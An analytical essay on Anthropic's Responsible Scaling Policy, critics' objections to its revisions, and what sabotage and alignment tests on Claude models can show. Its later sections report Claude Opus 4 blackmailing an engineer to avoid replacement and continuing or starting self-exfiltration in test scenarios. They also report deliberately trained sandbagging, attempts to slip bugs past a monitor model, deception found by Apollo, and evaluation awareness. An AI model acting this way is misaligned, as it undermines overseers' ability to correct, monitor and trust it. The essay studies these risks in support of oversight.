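By the same estimates, effective compute grew about 12-fold a year, not counting improvements made after the main training. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes a little under seven months, so the fourfold rule and the six-month rule would have required a full assessment at roughly the same time.

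### What Anthropic had to produce

Once a model reached AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard and write an affirmative case that "identifies the most immediate and relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals" and "explains how we have mitigated these risks to acceptable levels".

Anthropic promised to include, "as relevant", its overall reasoning, the mitigations in place (such as monitoring), and evidence on the model's capabilities and alignment.

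The affirmative case takes over where the Capability Report stops working. As long as Anthropic could argue that a model was not able to do a researcher's job, it did not have to argue that the model would be safe in that job. (The company also used the words "affirmative case" for the argument in a Capability Report, but that argument is only about ability.)

Most of the protection against sabotage would have had to come from the affirmative case. The ASL-3 Security Standard is designed to keep people from stealing a model. Anthropic did not require the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which is designed to keep people from misusing a model, at the AI R&D-4 threshold. Opus 4 already had both sets of ASL-3 safeguards because of the concern about weapons, so if it had also reached AI R&D-4, the main new requirement would have been the affirmative case.

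Anthropic did not define an acceptable level of risk or set a deadline for the affirmative case. It promised only to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. It had already done this for AI R&D-4 by publishing these requirements.

### Who decides, and who can object

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model was far enough below a threshold and whether the safeguards were adequate. According to Anthropic, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, took over as Responsible Scaling Officer from another co-founder in October 2024. If the two decided to release a model, they first had to share the decision, the underlying report and any feedback with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they did not need either body's approval.

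For Opus 4, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tested several versions from different stages of training and wrote the Capability Report. The Alignment Stress-Testing team then criticised the report independently. To be cautious, the testers included the scores of every version they had tried, not just the one Anthropic released. According to Anthropic, the report and the criticism went to the chief executive and the officer, who also had outside experts' views on the results.

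Anthropic defends this arrangement on practical grounds. The 2023 policy required the board to approve the tests in advance, but the most accurate tests changed so often that Anthropic found it easier to require a new argument each time. The drawback is that the officer had a great deal of influence over how the policy worked, because the same person helped to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, proposed changes to the policy and interpreted it. Where the wording was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the officer's or the chief executive's judgement and try to clarify the text later.

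Staff could also report suspected breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously. Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation and to provide a route to the board for reports about the officer's own conduct. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, found that staff file anonymous reports through an outside service called NAVEX, and that the channel also seems to be open to research partners and organisations that evaluate models. But it pointed out that this is not a complete whistleblowing policy, because it covers only suspected breaches of the RSP.

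Under that limit, an employee could report that Anthropic had skipped a required test. An employee who simply thought that a model had crossed the AI research threshold would not be reporting a breach, because the policy leaves that judgement to the two executives. Anthropic did promise separate ways for staff to raise concerns about its models' overall level of risk.

Anthropic also committed to publish summaries of its reports when it released a model, and to notify the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection.

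### If the safeguards are not ready

If Anthropic could not immediately put in place the ASL-3 safeguards a model needed, the chief executive and the officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. For example, the company might block certain responses or store the model's weights on an isolated network. If interim measures were not enough, Anthropic would have to replace the model with a less capable one, or delete its weights if the problem was security. Until it met the security standard, it could not train another model that was equally or more capable. Anthropic expected to need these stronger restrictions only rarely, because interim measures would usually be available.

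These penalties are severe on paper, but they suit theft and misuse better than sabotage. Anthropic did not explain what would happen if it wrote an affirmative case and the argument was weak. The case was a required safeguard for AI R&D-4, so the company would presumably have had to restrict the model until it could write a better case. But the detailed rules on interim measures, withdrawal and pauses concern only the ASL-3 standards, and Anthropic considered ASL-3 security sufficient on its own for training to continue.

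### Practice before the duty applied

Because Opus 4 was below the AI research threshold, no decision under the RSP depended on the pilot report of October 2025, which is why Anthropic called it "not currently load-bearing". The company finished the report on 26 October, about five months after releasing the model, so the release could not have depended on it. Anthropic let METR see additional evidence behind its judgement on the threshold, along with the Alignment Stress-Testing team's assessment of that evidence.

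Bowman and colleagues wanted to learn what an affirmative case would involve, find gaps in Anthropic's existing protections against autonomous models, and try out a process of internal and external review that the company could later rely on.

Anthropic's earlier attempts dealt with hypothetical models. In November 2024, Roger Grosse sketched some possible arguments on the company's Alignment Science blog. According to the forum post *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, the sketches were not an official plan, and Grosse warned that none of the arguments "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

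The pilot seems to have been useful practice. Bowman said that it took about six months, and that most of the work in the last several months was gathering information from hundreds of people about who would notice if a model did something strange, whom they would tell, and how quickly anyone would respond. The team found a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking, even though the argument about two or three of the nine pathways depended on those permissions. Bowman and colleagues also reported that the work had led Anthropic to change how it trained its models, to try to make their written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. If the company had started this work only when a model crossed the threshold, it might have had to delay the release by months or release the model without a finished argument.

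The team also learned that it could not write the kind of case it had planned, which would have rested on three largely independent arguments: that the model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend any, and that the company would catch it if it tried. These correspond closely to the evidence on capabilities, alignment and mitigations that the RSP calls for. Bowman said that none of the three was quite sufficient for existing models. The models were too capable for the first argument, at least for simple sabotage. The second almost worked, but the team could not rule out that something unusual might occasionally cause a model to depart from its normal behaviour. The third fell short because neither Anthropic nor any other leading developer had all the necessary monitoring in place. The team therefore defended a few dozen smaller claims and combined them differently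 for each pathway.

This partly supports the company's view that it could not have written good detailed rules years in advance. But it also gives reason to doubt that the duty should be triggered by what a model can do. If models below the threshold are already too capable for the company to argue that they could not carry out sabotage, then alignment and monitoring matter before the company has to present evidence about either.

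In the pilot, Anthropic found the risk from Opus 4 "very low, but not completely negligible". It also listed changes that would call this conclusion into question for a later model, including an improvement in reasoning equal to at least three months of progress at the pace of early 2025, a fivefold increase in one kind of training, and a use of the model that fewer than 25 technical staff could meaningfully observe. Anthropic decided that the report covered Claude Opus 4.1 but not the newer Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. This was consistent with its iterative approach, but it meant the report was already out of date for some of the company's models when it came out.

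The team called the document a "risk report" rather than a "safety case" partly because it did not want to claim that it had met a target set in advance. Bowman also explained that people in other industries often expect a safety case to rest on very rigorous methods and decades of failure statistics. AI safety had nothing comparable, so he preferred the weaker term.

That caution is reasonable, but it means the pilot was only partial preparation for the affirmative case. The affirmative case has to explain how Anthropic has reduced the risks "to acceptable levels", whereas a risk report only has to state what the risks are. To fulfil the duty, the company would also have had to decide how much risk was acceptable and defend its answer. It had not had to do this for any model by February 2026, when it replaced this version of the policy with version 3.0.

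## The critics' view: commitments that give way to commercial interests

Anthropic's critics doubt that the company should decide how much risk is acceptable, because it makes its money by releasing models. It also writes the rules for releasing them, judges whether a model has triggered a rule, and can change the rule before making that judgment.

On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Obsolete asked what a commitment means "if it can be walked back without public scrutiny". Nobody outside the company enforced the policy, and the only penalty for breaking it was a damaged reputation. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company could update the policy at any time, citing the roles of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Obsolete noted that the Trust seemed to have missed its own commitment to appoint three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024, as the company's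 website listed only four directors in May 2025. The apparent delay suggests that the check the spokesperson cited was incomplete, though it doesn't show that the Trust would accept a bad amendment.

This conflict of interest exists even if everyone involved is honest. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, says the old policy tied each level of capability to the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic could therefore lose a great deal commercially if it found that a model had reached a level, but would lose nothing if it found that the model had not.

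In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause in model training". Version 2.2 contains no such promise. It commits Anthropic only to develop and rehearse procedures for a pause and to warn "internal stakeholders" that one might happen. This is the change most directly connected to money, and it isn't listed in the changelog.

### October 2024: an argument replaces fixed tests

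Under the 2023 policy, a model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. The threshold was a 50 per cent success rate on a published list of tasks. If a model reached it before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to stop training and investigate. If the company decided that the test had been too strict, it could resume only after writing new tests and amending the public policy, with the board's approval. To get early warning, Anthropic aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute between the level that set off a test and the level it was concerned about.

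In version 2.0, Anthropic turned this trigger into a checkpoint that led to more testing, and replaced the fixed tests with a written argument that a model was far enough below each threshold. One reader, commenting on the company's announcement on LessWrong, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, objected that everything now depended on "the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan", the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The reader described Amodei as "hugely incentivized to decide to deploy models", because holding one back might endanger the company.

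Another reader thought this misdescribed both policies. The reader said the old policy had not fully specified its tests either. Under the new one, staff first had to argue that a model was below the threshold, and executives could only accept or reject that argument, which gave them a veto rather than an "all clear" button. The critic apologised and withdrew both points, but kept a narrower criticism that the first policy had at least tried to make its conditions depend on test results, whereas the new one made official "Anthropic crudely eyeballing the risk", which had probably been the practice all along.

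The narrower objection is sound, and the critic may have conceded too much. The 2023 tasks were placeholders, but an outsider could check a published result against "half of these tasks". To overrule a failed test, Anthropic also had to change a public document. After October 2024, it could make the same judgement in a report that the public saw only in summary. An executive veto adds protection only when the executives are more cautious than the staff who write the report, and those staff work for them.

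Anthropic's stated reason was that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too strict, and that specific methods went out of date. Its review of its first year under the policy supports this reasoning but also the critics' case. Besides the late tests and substituted tasks, Anthropic admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, which version 2.0 then dropped. A critic could accurately say that the company missed a target and removed it, while Anthropic said, also accurately, that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. Dropping a number that nobody could measure seems reasonable, but the decision to drop fixed tests altogether is harder to justify, because Anthropic could have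 kept a few as a minimum and required the argument as well.

Anthropic's decision not to require ASL-3 for early self-replication fits the 2023 policy, which already described a model with that ability as unlikely to survive in the outside world or get past even simple security. The critic on LessWrong was more worried about the new threshold, the ability to do AI research. The critic thought that if this ability was potentially catastrophic, it was an odd place to start requiring stronger safeguards.

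Neither side of that exchange discussed what the rewrite removed about sabotage. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a review of version 2.0, points out that the old policy dealt with "containment", which covered both a model escaping and someone stealing it, though it required few protections against escape at ASL-3. The new policy dealt only with security. Apart from a brief mention of autonomous replication, it had nothing on models copying themselves to outside computers, on scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own goals) or on control (measures that limit the harm even a hostile model could do).

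The change in version 2.0 that most weakened the written protection against sabotage was making monitoring optional. In the 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to keep records of all internal use of any ASL-3 model for at least 30 days and to check them for "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions". A model that reached the self-replication mark would have triggered this requirement. By version 2.2, a model that reached the AI research threshold triggered only the security standard and the affirmative case, in which monitoring was one example of a safeguard that Anthropic might describe. The company explained in general terms that less prescriptive rules would let it adapt its safeguards as it learned more. That is a reason not to dictate how to monitor a model, but it doesn't explain why monitoring became optional.

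SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, also thought version 2.0 was weaker. In October 2024, before either of the 2025 revisions, it lowered Anthropic's rating from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5, mainly because the company had moved away from precisely defined thresholds and safeguards. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), SaferAI later changed its method to score 65 criteria, from 0 per cent if a company's framework didn't mention a principle to 100 per cent for exemplary practice. Anthropic came first in July 2025 with 35 per cent, which SaferAI still classed as weak.

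The two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, explain that the newer criteria adapt established risk-management principles from other high-risk industries. A low score shows that a company's document is far from those principles. It doesn't measure how dangerous the company's models are or explain why the company changed its policy.

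### March 2025: the promise to define the next level

In 2023, Anthropic committed to define its ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained a model that needed ASL-3, so that the next set of warning signs would be ready in advance. Anthropic dropped this promise in version 2.1, from 31 March 2025. It said in the changelog that keeping the promise would add "unnecessary complexity", because capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels. Instead, it promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards.

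Less than eight weeks later, Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3. When Obsolete asked about the missing definition, the spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and referred to the October 2024 rewrite. After publication, the company added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs, which the 2023 text confirms. Version 2.2 also left the content of the ASL-4 safeguards against weapons to "a future update".

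Anthropic stated the change plainly in the policy's own changelog. But on the web page where it logs revisions, it described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and presented the new promise without mentioning the one it replaced.

The old deadline mattered for sabotage because Anthropic had foreseen in 2023 that a misaligned ASL-4 model might be aware enough to hide its abilities in some tests. It would be better to work on that problem before such a model existed. Anthropic had not stopped looking ahead, though. It tested Opus 4 against the higher thresholds before releasing it and concluded that the model did not need ASL-4.

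Anthropic had an adequate reason to drop the numbered levels. By then, a model could need stronger security without needing stronger protection against misuse, and the numbering had become confusing (AI R&D-4, for example, required ASL-3 security). But Anthropic could have kept the deadline by promising to publish tests for the next threshold in each area before training a model that reached the current one.

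The timing gives critics a better argument than the wording does. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had not needed ASL-3 safeguards, but that the company had begun putting them in place because it expected models in the near future to need them. It had even thought Sonnet 3.7 might be the first, according to its *Activating ASL3 protections*. Anthropic released that model in February 2025. So when it dropped the promise at the end of March, it had good reason to think the promise would soon apply. It may have been avoiding an obligation, or it may have noticed that the promise was badly drafted only because it was about to apply.

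### May 2025: the insider exclusion

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Opus 4. Until then, the ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excluded anyone with standing access to systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access. Anthropic still promised robust controls against other insiders.

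Critics objected before the end of the month. Outsiders could not tell how many people the exclusion covered, because Anthropic published no number and did not explain which systems "process model weights". If ordinary research on a model required access to those systems, the exclusion might cover much of the technical staff. It was also unclear whether the exclusion covered people at the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models.

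Critics also objected that the exclusion might weaken protection against outsiders. Anthropic still promised to be highly protected against organised criminals and corporate spies, but such groups often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that isn't secure against its own staff may not be secure against them either.

The company argued that, for biological and similar weapons, the main danger was large numbers of people gaining access to a model without safeguards. It considered theft less likely to cause this than a universal jailbreak, a method of defeating the safeguards that works on almost any request. It also argued that only a relatively small number of employees might be capable of theft. A stolen model could still spread, but these reasons adequately justify making insider theft a lower priority.

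Anthropic's argument that the danger at the AI research threshold generally lay in sabotage rather than theft is less convincing. Five months later, in the pilot report, Anthropic included self-exfiltration among its nine pathways, along with leaks that could help less careful developers. Some controls on staff would also hinder a model trying to copy itself. If an employee needs a colleague's approval to reach the weights, a model working with that employee's permissions needs it too.

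In October 2024, Anthropic had listed this kind of control among its plans for ASL-3. It intended to require approval from more than one person and to remove persistent high-level access to the weights. It called the plans non-binding, and the May revision doesn't show that it abandoned them, but after that revision it could meet its own standard without carrying them out.

ASL-3 security also had to be enough for every model between AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, the point at which AI progress doubles in speed. A model just below AI R&D-5 would be extremely valuable to a rival company or a foreign state, so theft would be a serious concern even if sabotage was the most immediate danger at AI R&D-4.

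The timing made critics suspect that the safeguards Anthropic had ready in May met the new wording but not the old. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written after the 2026 rewrite, thezvi said that openly giving up a commitment was much better than "silently changing the RSP right before a release", probably referring to this episode. "Silently" is too strong, since Anthropic published the new text with a changelog and a marked-up comparison. But it called the change a "minor revision", and neither the changelog nor the web page explains why the change came that week.

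There is no public evidence that Anthropic failed to meet the old standard. It might have met it with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep, which the policy allowed. The company also chose to release Opus 4 under ASL-3 without establishing that the model needed it. If it had only wanted to avoid a burden, it could have argued that Opus 4 was still below the weapons threshold. But once it had publicly committed to ASL-3, Anthropic would have had a motive to make the standard easier to meet.

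### The competitor footnote

Both the 2023 policy and version 2.2 let Anthropic relax the rules if someone else behaves recklessly, but under very different conditions.

| | 2023 policy | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose behaviour counts | A "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state | Any other developer at the frontier |
| How bad it must be | Likely to lead to an imminent global catastrophe, with AI helpful in stopping it | A serious risk for the world, from passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
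| What Anthropic must do | Consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case in public | Acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate |

Anthropic had also changed its principle on competitors' models. In 2023, it wrote that it would not count other companies' models when deciding whether one of its own had become safe enough for a lower level. It wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and thought that danger from other models would not make danger from its own acceptable. By version 2.2, it reasoned that if a competitor was already creating a serious risk, the increase "attributable to us would be small", so it might lower its required safeguards.

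Every developer in a race can use this argument. If each treats its own contribution as a small addition to everyone else's, none has to slow down, and their combined contribution may be very large.

Whether the addition is small depends on the kind of risk. If a criminal can already get help with a weapon from a competitor's unguarded model, a second unguarded model may add little. Sabotage is different, because the risk from one company's misaligned model adds to the risk from another's. If, for illustration, a competitor's model had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and Anthropic's model independently had a 2 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of them did so would be 1 − (0.90 × 0.98), or 11.8 per cent. Anthropic's model would have added 1.8 percentage points, nearly the whole of its own risk. The footnote does not distinguish between the two cases, although it applies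 to the AI research threshold as well as the weapons thresholds.

There is a serious safety argument for some provision of this kind. If the most careful developer stops and the others carry on, it may lose its influence over how they behave and its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. But this argument is about the good Anthropic could do by continuing to develop frontier models, and it doesn't show that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small.

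Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the company's record on this point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from February 2026. He wrote that the policy had always included language about revising key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this. A reader replied to the post, recalling that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind them in this way.

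The text mostly supports Karnofsky, although the 2023 exception was far narrower than the later one. The reader's account of private conversations is impossible to check, but it fits Karnofsky's admission about the impression people had formed. If employees did describe the policy as binding, an accurate footnote would not have corrected what they told people in person.

In its complete 2026 rewrite, Anthropic replaced the footnote with an appendix on competitors. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that other developers' policies also make their actions depend on what competitors do.

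### A threshold that leads to a document

Opus 4 already had ASL-3 security, so reaching the AI research threshold would have added little more than a document to what Anthropic had to do. Critics thought this was a weak response to a model that could do a researcher's job, especially since Anthropic could run many copies of it at once.

The document would have had to show that the risks were "acceptable", a word that no version of the policy defined. In 2023, Anthropic defined catastrophes by the scale of harm, for example thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it never specified how likely a catastrophe could be before it considered the risk unacceptable. The definition also covered only harm that a model caused directly, while most of the sabotage Anthropic later described would lead to a catastrophe indirectly, through a corrupted successor or a misled government.

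In a second post about the 2026 rewrite, thezvi made the objection in a form that also applies to the affirmative case. Anthropic promises to make a good argument, but "They decide what is a good argument." On this view, a company can always find an argument that convinces it if a release matters enough.

The best reply is that nobody could have set a meaningful numerical limit. The pilot report reached no agreed estimate of the risk, and a limit of, say, one in a thousand would have been useless without a way to measure it. Critics can at least challenge a written argument, as METR did when it questioned the ratings for targeted sabotage and poisoned training data.

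But that only works if outsiders can read the argument. Version 2.2 did not require outside approval of the affirmative case, or say explicitly that Anthropic would publish it. It promised public summaries for models that Anthropic released. For models it used only internally or gave a limited release, Anthropic expected to share the details of its tests with a US government body instead. This was a serious gap for sabotage, because the company thought much of the danger would come from its own use of its models.

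Some critics would have preferred the duty to begin at the earlier checkpoint for software tasks, which Opus 4 was close to in May 2025. Anthropic would then have practiced writing affirmative cases before it had a model that could replace its researchers, and Bowman's account of how long the pilot took suggests that the company needed the practice. The pilot provided some practice, but Anthropic wrote it voluntarily.

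### What is known about the motive

Anthropic removed or loosened several commitments in its policy, in two cases shortly before they would have applied. Commercial pressure would explain this pattern, but so would a sincere belief that the earlier rules had been badly designed, and the changes alone do not establish the reason.

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and published a letter explaining why. In passages quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*, he wrote that he had often found it hard "to truly let our values govern our actions". He said he had seen this in himself, in society at large and at Anthropic, where staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

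Business Today's *Anthropic's head of AI safety Mrinank Sharma resigns* (2026) treated the letter as raising questions about the company's culture, and PC Gamer took it to imply that Anthropic might be departing from its principles to compete. That is a natural interpretation, though Sharma did not say in those passages that the pressures were commercial, and he did not mention the RSP, any particular model or sabotage. Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". The letter is first-hand evidence that a senior safety researcher felt pressure at Anthropic to compromise on his values, but not that such pressure produced any of the changes described here.

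A record of how Anthropic made one of these decisions would be better evidence. If its security staff had advised keeping the old insider standard and executives had overruled them to protect the release date of Opus 4, the critics would have proof. The timing would look much less suspicious if the staff had asked for the change months earlier because the old wording made no sense. Anthropic has published the wording of each change and a short justification, but not the internal discussion behind it.

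Much of the critics' case does not depend on Anthropic's motive. Outsiders who relied on the 2023 promise about ASL-4 lost the same protection whether Anthropic dropped it out of a sincere concern for simplicity or to save time before a release.

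## What tests for sabotage can show

Anthropic justified most of its decisions about sabotage with test results. It used some tests to decide that no model had reached the AI research threshold, and others to argue that Claude Opus 4 was unlikely to undermine the company. Someone can accept all these results and still doubt Anthropic's conclusions, because a model that behaves well in a test may not behave well elsewhere.

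Some tests measure whether a model can commit sabotage. A model's failure is reassuring only if the testers got it to do its best. Other tests measure whether a model is inclined to misbehave, by giving it an opportunity and perhaps a reason, but not asking it to. Good behaviour in these tests is reassuring only if the situation resembles the model's real work and the model takes it to be real.

### Four tests of ability in 2024

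In October 2024, Anthropic tested only ability, using Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

To find out whether a model could mislead people, the researchers asked participants to make decisions for fictional businesses and gave them more information than they could absorb without a model's help. They instructed the model to steer participants towards a wrong decision without looking suspicious. Some versions pushed harder than others, and a control version didn't try to influence anyone. Participants who worked with the most aggressive version made the correct decision less often, but they also became more suspicious of it. The subtler versions had no statistically significant effect, but an experiment this small could easily miss a modest one.

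Many participants noticed the attempt, or discovered it when they checked the model's work. Others seemed to accept the advice without scepticism. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the model had manipulated these people skilfully or had succeeded only because they were apathetic or too trusting. This limits what the experiment shows about the model, though real companies also employ apathetic and trusting people.

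The coding test was a game in which an attacking model tried to slip bugs into a codebase and a defending model reviewed its work. The attacker won about 10 per cent of the time against Claude 3 Opus and about 1 per cent against the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers had set up the game to favour the attacker in several ways, so they did not treat either figure as a sign of current danger.

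For the sandbagging test, researchers trained a model to perform badly when tested for dangerous abilities and normally otherwise. Its performance on the dangerous tasks dropped to 36.1 per cent of its usual level. Safety training meant to stop models from holding back then raised it to 95.6 per cent of that level.

These percentages matter for a policy based on thresholds. Suppose a model could solve 60 per cent of the problems in a test, and the threshold for stronger safeguards was 50 per cent. If it sandbagged to the same degree, it would solve about 22 per cent and appear harmless. After the corrective training it would solve about 57 per cent, and the company would know to apply the safeguards. But the researchers had created the sandbagging themselves, and the experiment doesn't show whether a habit that a model picks up by accident during its main training would be harder or easier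 to remove.

In the last test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded conversations between a user and another model for harmfulness. The researchers secretly told it to rate everything as harmless without arousing the suspicion of a third model, which stood in for a human supervisor. It lowered the scores, but the third model became more suspicious, so the attempt failed by the researchers' standard.

They concluded that minimal mitigations were enough for these two models, but that developers would probably soon need stronger mitigations and more realistic tests. Their forecast was fairly accurate. A year later, Bowman no longer thought Anthropic could offer much reassurance by arguing that its models were incapable of simple sabotage.

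### Testing a model together with its safeguards

In the coding game, a better reviewer cut the attacker's success rate by a factor of ten, which shows why the researchers measured the ability to sabotage against particular safeguards. They estimated how likely sabotage was to succeed under a given amount of oversight.

A company can use such an estimate to decide how much oversight it needs. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about seven attempts. A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time would need about 69 attempts to have the same chance. Many of the failed attempts would leave evidence, and the company could withdraw the model long before then. Weak safeguards can therefore be enough if the model is also weak and someone investigates the failures.

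The estimate goes out of date whenever the company releases a stronger model or relaxes its reviews, and it applies only if the safeguards in the test resemble those in daily use. The coding game assumed that the defender was honest, but if a company uses copies of one model both to write code and to review it, a fault in that model could affect both.

Anthropic ran three more tests of this kind on Opus 4 in 2025 and found that the model was poor at carrying out complex sabotage without leaving evidence an automated monitor could catch. However, the company was not highly confident that it had brought out the model's full ability.

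### The audit of Claude Opus 4

For Opus 4, Anthropic also examined what the model was inclined to do. Before the release in May 2025, it carried out its first alignment audit, a search for hidden goals, deception, flattery of users, attempts to hide dangerous abilities and willingness to sabotage safeguards. The team used well over a dozen methods and spent hundreds of hours interacting with the model and earlier versions from its training. In one method, another AI model acted as auditor. It invented a scenario, played the people in it, and changed its approach as it went along to draw out bad behaviour.

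The audit found no sign of systematic deception or a coherent hidden goal, but Opus 4 did some alarming things in extreme situations.

The best-known finding is that Opus 4 often attempted blackmail in a test. Anthropic had it act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The instructions also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails said the new system was more capable and shared its values, and more often when they implied that the new system didn't share them.

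Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When other options existed, Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision. The 84 per cent rate therefore applies to one situation built to produce blackmail, and it provides almost no evidence of how often the model would meet such a situation. This is why Anthropic could also describe such extreme actions as "rare and difficult to elicit". But the result disproves the claim that Opus 4 would never act against the people in charge of it.

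Anthropic found a similar contrast in tests of self-exfiltration. Opus 4 started to copy itself to an outside server in only a few instances, generally when it faced extremely harmful retraining and the server belonged to people equipped to handle a copy safely. In one case, the model found evidence that its creators were about to retrain it for a Russian mercenary group, though Anthropic admitted that this evidence stretched plausibility. But if the scenario began with an escape already under way, Opus 4 generally continued it. Anthropic attributed this to excessive deference to instructions, which here seemed to come from an earlier copy of the model. It added measures against the behaviour only very late in training, and the behaviour was still largely present in the released model. Anthropic relied on its security to prevent a real escape.

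Opus 4 was nearly always open about what it was doing in these cases, which Anthropic found somewhat reassuring. The company reasoned that if the model had also been making many subtle attempts, testers would have noticed at least a few moderately subtle ones. This is a good argument if a model's attempts vary in quality, as an unreliable model's probably would, but it is much weaker if the model can tell in advance which attempts people would notice.

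Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined an early version of Opus 4 under contract with Anthropic. It found more strategic deception than in any other frontier model it had studied and advised against deploying that version "either internally or externally". Apollo did not think the model was capable enough to cause a catastrophe through such deception, and found it less capable of sabotaging other AI models than two of its predecessors.

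Anthropic had seen much the same in its own tests. It blamed the early version's readiness to obey harmful instructions, a problem it later largely corrected, partly by restoring some training data it had accidentally left out. Most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and some used unconvincing details such as a company called "SocialMedia Co." Anthropic believed that the final model behaved about as well as other released models in comparable scenarios. It had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, though, so for that version readers have the company's assurance rather than an outside finding. Repeating the tests before the release would have been the obvious way to check whether the corrections had worked.

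There is some independent reason to trust the audit. In two earlier exercises, the methods used in it were enough to find faults that Anthropic's researchers had deliberately hidden in models. But an audit can miss behaviour that takes a long time to appear. Before the release, Anthropic's testers were largely reassured by how Opus 4 responded to simulated users with delusions, because it gently contradicted them early in a conversation. After the release, a larger investigation found that the model became too encouraging if the user kept insisting. This has little to do with sabotage, but a tester who stops too early could also miss a slow change of behaviour in research work.

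The audit also depended on the model not recognising that it was being tested. Such recognition, called evaluation awareness, was visible in the text of about 5 per cent of the automated auditor's conversations with Opus 4. The model had usually noticed something obvious, such as how odd it would be for anyone to let an AI system take high-stakes actions. Anthropic saw no significant change in the model's behaviour in those conversations and took this as slight additional assurance. That assessment seems fair, since the 5 per cent figure counts only the conversations in which the model wrote down its suspicion. Anthropic still made the audit one of the main supports for its estimate of very low risk, which METR accepted with objections.

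### No leaks in 110 runs

The audit combined many methods, so its strength is hard to express as a number. A smaller test in the pilot report is easier to quantify. The researchers gave Opus 4 an earlier version of the standard instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and let it discover documents that seemed to expose severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI developer. They wrote 11 scenarios and ran each ten times. Opus 4 leaked nothing in any of the 110 runs.

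Zero leaks in 110 runs doesn't mean that the probability of a leak is zero. Suppose the model leaks with probability *p* in each run, and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no leaks at all is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 110 times. To find the highest rate that fits the result reasonably well, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)¹¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/110) ≈ 0.027

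If the true rate were above 2.7 per cent, a clean result would have occurred less than one time in 20. Statisticians call 2.7 per cent a 95 per cent upper bound on the rate. Lower rates are consistent with the result. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the test would have come out clean about a third of the time.

The calculation treats all 110 runs as independent evidence, which probably gives them too much weight. The ten runs of each scenario use the same documents and instructions, and differ only through chance in how the model writes its answers. If the scenario almost entirely determines what the model does, its ten runs will give the same result, and the test has in effect produced only 11 observations. The bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/11), or about 24 per cent.

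The effective number of independent tests may lie between the number of scenarios and the number of runs. Survey statisticians estimate it for clustered data like this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + 9*r*, where *r* measures how alike the ten runs of one scenario are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

| How alike the runs of one scenario are | Effective number of observations | Upper bound on the leak rate |
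|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (*r* = 0) | 110 | 2.7% |
| Halfway (*r* = 0.5) | 20 | 14% |
| Identical (*r* = 1) | 11 | 24% |

The test can't show which row is right, because there were no leaks and *r* can't be estimated from results that don't vary. Running each scenario a hundred times would therefore have helped less than writing a hundred scenarios.

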